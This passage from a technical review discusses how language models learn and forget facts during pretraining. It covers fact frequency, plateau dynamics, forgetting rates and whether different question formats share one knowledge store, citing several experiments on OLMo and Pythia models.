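The formula underestimates this model's measured accuracy of 85% on the most frequent facts. The model's 12% accuracy on facts without any such sentence probably comes from educated guesses and from mentions that the count missed.

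Facts were grouped by how many sentences they had appeared in so far, so a fact could change groups during training. Accuracy within each group rose at first, then changed little in the rarer groups. A fact that reaches 100 sentences halfway through training is twice as frequent as one that takes the whole run to reach 100. If the two are about equally likely to be recalled, recall depends on the total number of appearances, as in the toy model, where the growth of a subject's weights depends on its frequency multiplied by the training time.

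The shape of the curve fits the toy model less well. In the toy model, recall improves quickly after a long phase with no visible progress, whereas the Wikipedia models improve gradually as the count rises from 10 to 1,000. Sharp thresholds could still produce this gradual curve if some facts need far more sentences than others, or if the counts are inaccurate.

The counts are rough. A sentence can mention Boeing and the 747 without stating that Boeing makes the aircraft. Names are also ambiguous. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Buffalo", which can mean a city, a football team or an animal. The paper links 400 million mentions in Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", to the right person, place or thing. At least 97% of the passages retrieved with these links were about the intended subject, even when many were retrieved per name.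 The figure dropped to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names.

### Speed or capacity

Models could recall frequent facts better because they learn them faster or because their capacity is limited, since a model too small to store every fact does best by storing the most frequent ones. More training would distinguish these explanations, because the model would eventually learn the rare facts as well only if speed were the limit.

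*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) favours the capacity explanation. Across 16 finished models from four families, recall quality for scholarly references followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and topic frequency. The curve explained about 60% of the variation. At its lower end, the models produced what the paper calls "templated fabrication", answers with the right form but invented content. This resembles a relation-only stage that never ended for the rarest topics. But larger models can also learn faster, so an effect of size on finished models doesn't prove that the smaller ones had reached their capacity.

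Experiments that train models of different sizes on the same data disagree about which facts benefit from greater size. Christoph and colleagues found that it helped mainly with rarer facts. Gottesman and colleagues, whose models had 170 million to a billion weights, found that it helped with facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages and made little difference below that. Their different tests may explain the disagreement. Christoph and colleagues had models rank a list of given answers, which rewards partial knowledge of a rare fact, whereas Gottesman and colleagues required models to produce the answer.

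### Why many plateaus can add up to a smooth curve

None of these curves has a long plateau in overall recall. This doesn't refute the toy model, because a simple calculation shows that plateaus of very different lengths can average out to a smooth curve.

Suppose there are a million facts, and the *i*-th most frequent appears in proportion to 1/*i*, which is a common approximation for words and names in real text. Each fact has a loss of ln 8 = 2.08 nats until it has appeared a certain number of times, and a loss of 0 afterwards. If the most frequent fact reaches that number at time 1, the *i*-th reaches it at time *i*. At time *t*, the model has therefore learned the *t* most frequent facts, and the average training loss on facts is

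$$L(t)=\ln 8\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10^6}1/i}\right)\approx \ln 8\left(1-\frac{\ln t}{\ln 10^6}\right)$$

The table uses the exact sums.

| Training time | Share of facts learned | Average loss on facts (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

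The loss falls nearly in a straight line against the logarithm of training time, by about a third of a nat for every tenfold increase, even though each fact goes through a plateau and a sudden drop. The biographies show a plateau because every person in them appears equally often, so all the drops come at about the same time.

Other frequency distributions also give smooth curves. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common fact is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with α above 1, and the number of facts is very large, the loss falls as $t^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, where $t$ is the training time. For α = 2, the loss falls as $t^{-1/2}$.

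A smooth loss curve is not evidence of hidden plateaus, because facts that improve gradually from the start would also produce a smooth curve. Distinguishing the two cases would require grouping facts of nearly equal frequency and plotting the loss on each group's answers separately. The toy model predicts a plateau for each group, lasting about ten times as long for facts that are ten times as rare. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for loss because it can stay at zero while the right answer becomes steadily more probable.

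In the biography experiments, attention patterns learned on some people made it easier for the model to learn about others. If real pretraining works like this, only the facts learned early would have a long plateau, and the model would start learning later ones as soon as they appeared in the training text.

### New facts during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed something close to this. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In most runs, a passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, in one of the batch's 2,048 sequences. After every step, they measured the log probability of the right words in 1,800 test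 sentences.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the log probability rose immediately after each appearance of the passage, including the first, with no sign of a plateau beforehand. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for paraphrases, and least for conclusions that required combining several sentences. The gain per appearance was no larger after 1.5 trillion training tokens than after 170 billion, but it was larger in the 7-billion model than in the 1-billion model.

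This fits the idea that a model develops the attention patterns for learning facts early and then reuses them. The earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model gave much less stable results than later ones, so smaller models may need more training to develop these patterns. But the measurements don't show what the attention heads were doing, and they start too late to show whether the model went through a plateau in its first 170 billion tokens.

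### Keeping a fact once the model has learned it

After each rise, the log probability in Chang and colleagues' experiment fell again. They found that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps. The models forgot faster when the ten passages were identical than when they were paraphrases. Identical passages produced larger gains, but after 2,000 steps both versions had about the same result. Larger batches reduced forgetting.

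This kind of forgetting can't happen with orthogonal embeddings, but some is likely when embeddings overlap. The decay therefore contradicts the simplest version of the toy model but is compatible with an associative memory.

It also suggests another reason why frequent facts do better. Suppose each appearance of a fact adds a gain *g* to the log probability of the answer, and a share *r* of the accumulated gain survives until the next appearance. The gain then levels off at

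$$g+gr+gr^2+\dots=\frac{g}{1-r}$$

If 90% of the gain survives between appearances, the total can reach 10*g*. If the fact appears less often and only half survives, the total stops at 2*g* however long training continues. This calculation ignores the power-law form of the decay, but it illustrates Chang and colleagues' explanation for poor recall of rare facts, which is that later forgetting dilutes each small gain. In the toy model, by contrast, rare facts only take longer to learn.

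The Wikipedia models of Christoph and colleagues had stable accuracies, which counts somewhat against this account. If the time between appearances were decisive, accuracy should be lower for a fact that appeared 100 times over the whole run than for one that appeared 100 times in half the run. However, the model's general improvement during training could have hidden such a difference, and five billion tokens may be too short a run to reveal it.

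Chang and colleagues' invented facts disappeared from the training text after at most ten appearances, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model keeps facts that continue to appear. Gottesman and colleagues did test this by training a model with a billion weights on the annotated Wikipedia text and asking it the same questions every 20,000 steps. They grouped the facts by how many passages mentioned both the subject and the answer within each interval.

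The model learned frequent facts more often, but it also forgot them more often. Among facts with more than 1,000 such passages in an interval, 5.2% went from a correct to a wrong answer. Among facts with no more than ten passages, the model still learned 8%. The timing also depended on the relation. The model did most of its learning about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and most of its learning about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

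At face value, this contradicts the prediction, because the model lost facts while they still appeared in the text, but there are milder explanations. Forgetting may rise with frequency because the model had learned more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget. Passages that mention a subject and its answer also don't always state the fact. For the most frequent facts, the model answered correctly more often when a larger share of the passages named both instead of using a pronoun or a description.

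The test exaggerates changes. If the right answer and a wrong one are almost equally probable, a tiny shift in their probabilities turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Gottesman and colleagues found some support for this in a separate experiment, where they put a false statement into the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether the model repeated it. Facts that the model had switched between getting right and wrong more often during training were easier to override, which suggests that it had never learned them well.

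Strict tests have the same problem in research on word-for-word memorisation. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), much of the memorisation in Pythia develops gradually, token by token, before step 20,000. A test that requires the model to reproduce a passage exactly detects it only later. Finding out how much of the forgetting is real would require repeating the Wikipedia experiment and measuring the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers.

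### One store for every task

The last prediction does not match the model's behaviour. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 facts at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, 100 of them from the main part of pretraining. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format, including an open question, a sentence to complete, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement.

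A fact counted as available in a format when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. A model counted as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were available in that format. If all formats used the same store, a fact available in one should also be available in every other format the model was competent in.

This did not hold in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases the researchers could test for the smaller model, and in 50.3% for a model with 32 billion weights. Changing the probability threshold moved the smaller model's figure by at most three percentage points, but a threshold of 0.8 lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5%.

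Failures were more common when a fact was first available in a format that offers a choice of answers. Leaving aside true-or-false statements, such facts appeared on time in another format in only 3% to 42% of cases. The range was 40% to 90% for facts first available in a format where the model has to produce the answer. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one.

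A single associative memory would show the same difference, because crosstalk causes far fewer errors with a handful of candidates than with a thousand. It would correctly answer many multiple-choice questions whose open versions it gets wrong, using the same weights for both.

Crosstalk doesn't explain the opposite failures, where the model could produce an answer but not choose it from a list. A lack of skill might explain them, since a model that gets only a quarter of the facts right in a format may still have trouble with the format itself, such as matching the answer to the right letter.

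Elhelo and colleagues therefore also looked for separate stores in finished models. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads. Disabling the set had to remove the answer but leave other facts and formats intact, and copying its activity into a prompt without the subject's name had to restore the answer. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling such sets for facts about official languages lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in the intended format and by at most 8% in the other cases.

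This shows that formats depend on partly different components, but the model may still store the answer only once. The search rewarded sets that affected only one format, so it would miss any component that all formats share. A set could also contain components that connect one format to a shared store. Elhelo and colleagues note that their sets may not contain everything a model uses to encode a fact.

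*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives an example where the connection is missing. After Pythia models learned facts as ordinary statements, they could complete sentences ending in "is" but usually failed when the same facts were requested in a list format ending in a colon. For capitals, the model with 410 million weights got none of the list questions right. Rewriting the questions to end in "is" raised its accuracy to 94.8%. Leaving the questions unchanged and adding a vector that represents the difference between the two formats to the model's internal state raised it to 94.5%.

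The answers must already have been in the weights, and one general change, the same for every country, was enough to make them available. Earlier training on list questions about unrelated facts had a similar effect, with an accuracy of 97.7%. This fits the toy model's division between a filter and a memory better than it fits a separate store for each format. A test that uses only one kind of prompt can therefore seriously underestimate what a checkpoint has stored. A fact may seem to appear late in pretraining only because the model had not yet learned to respond to that kind of question.
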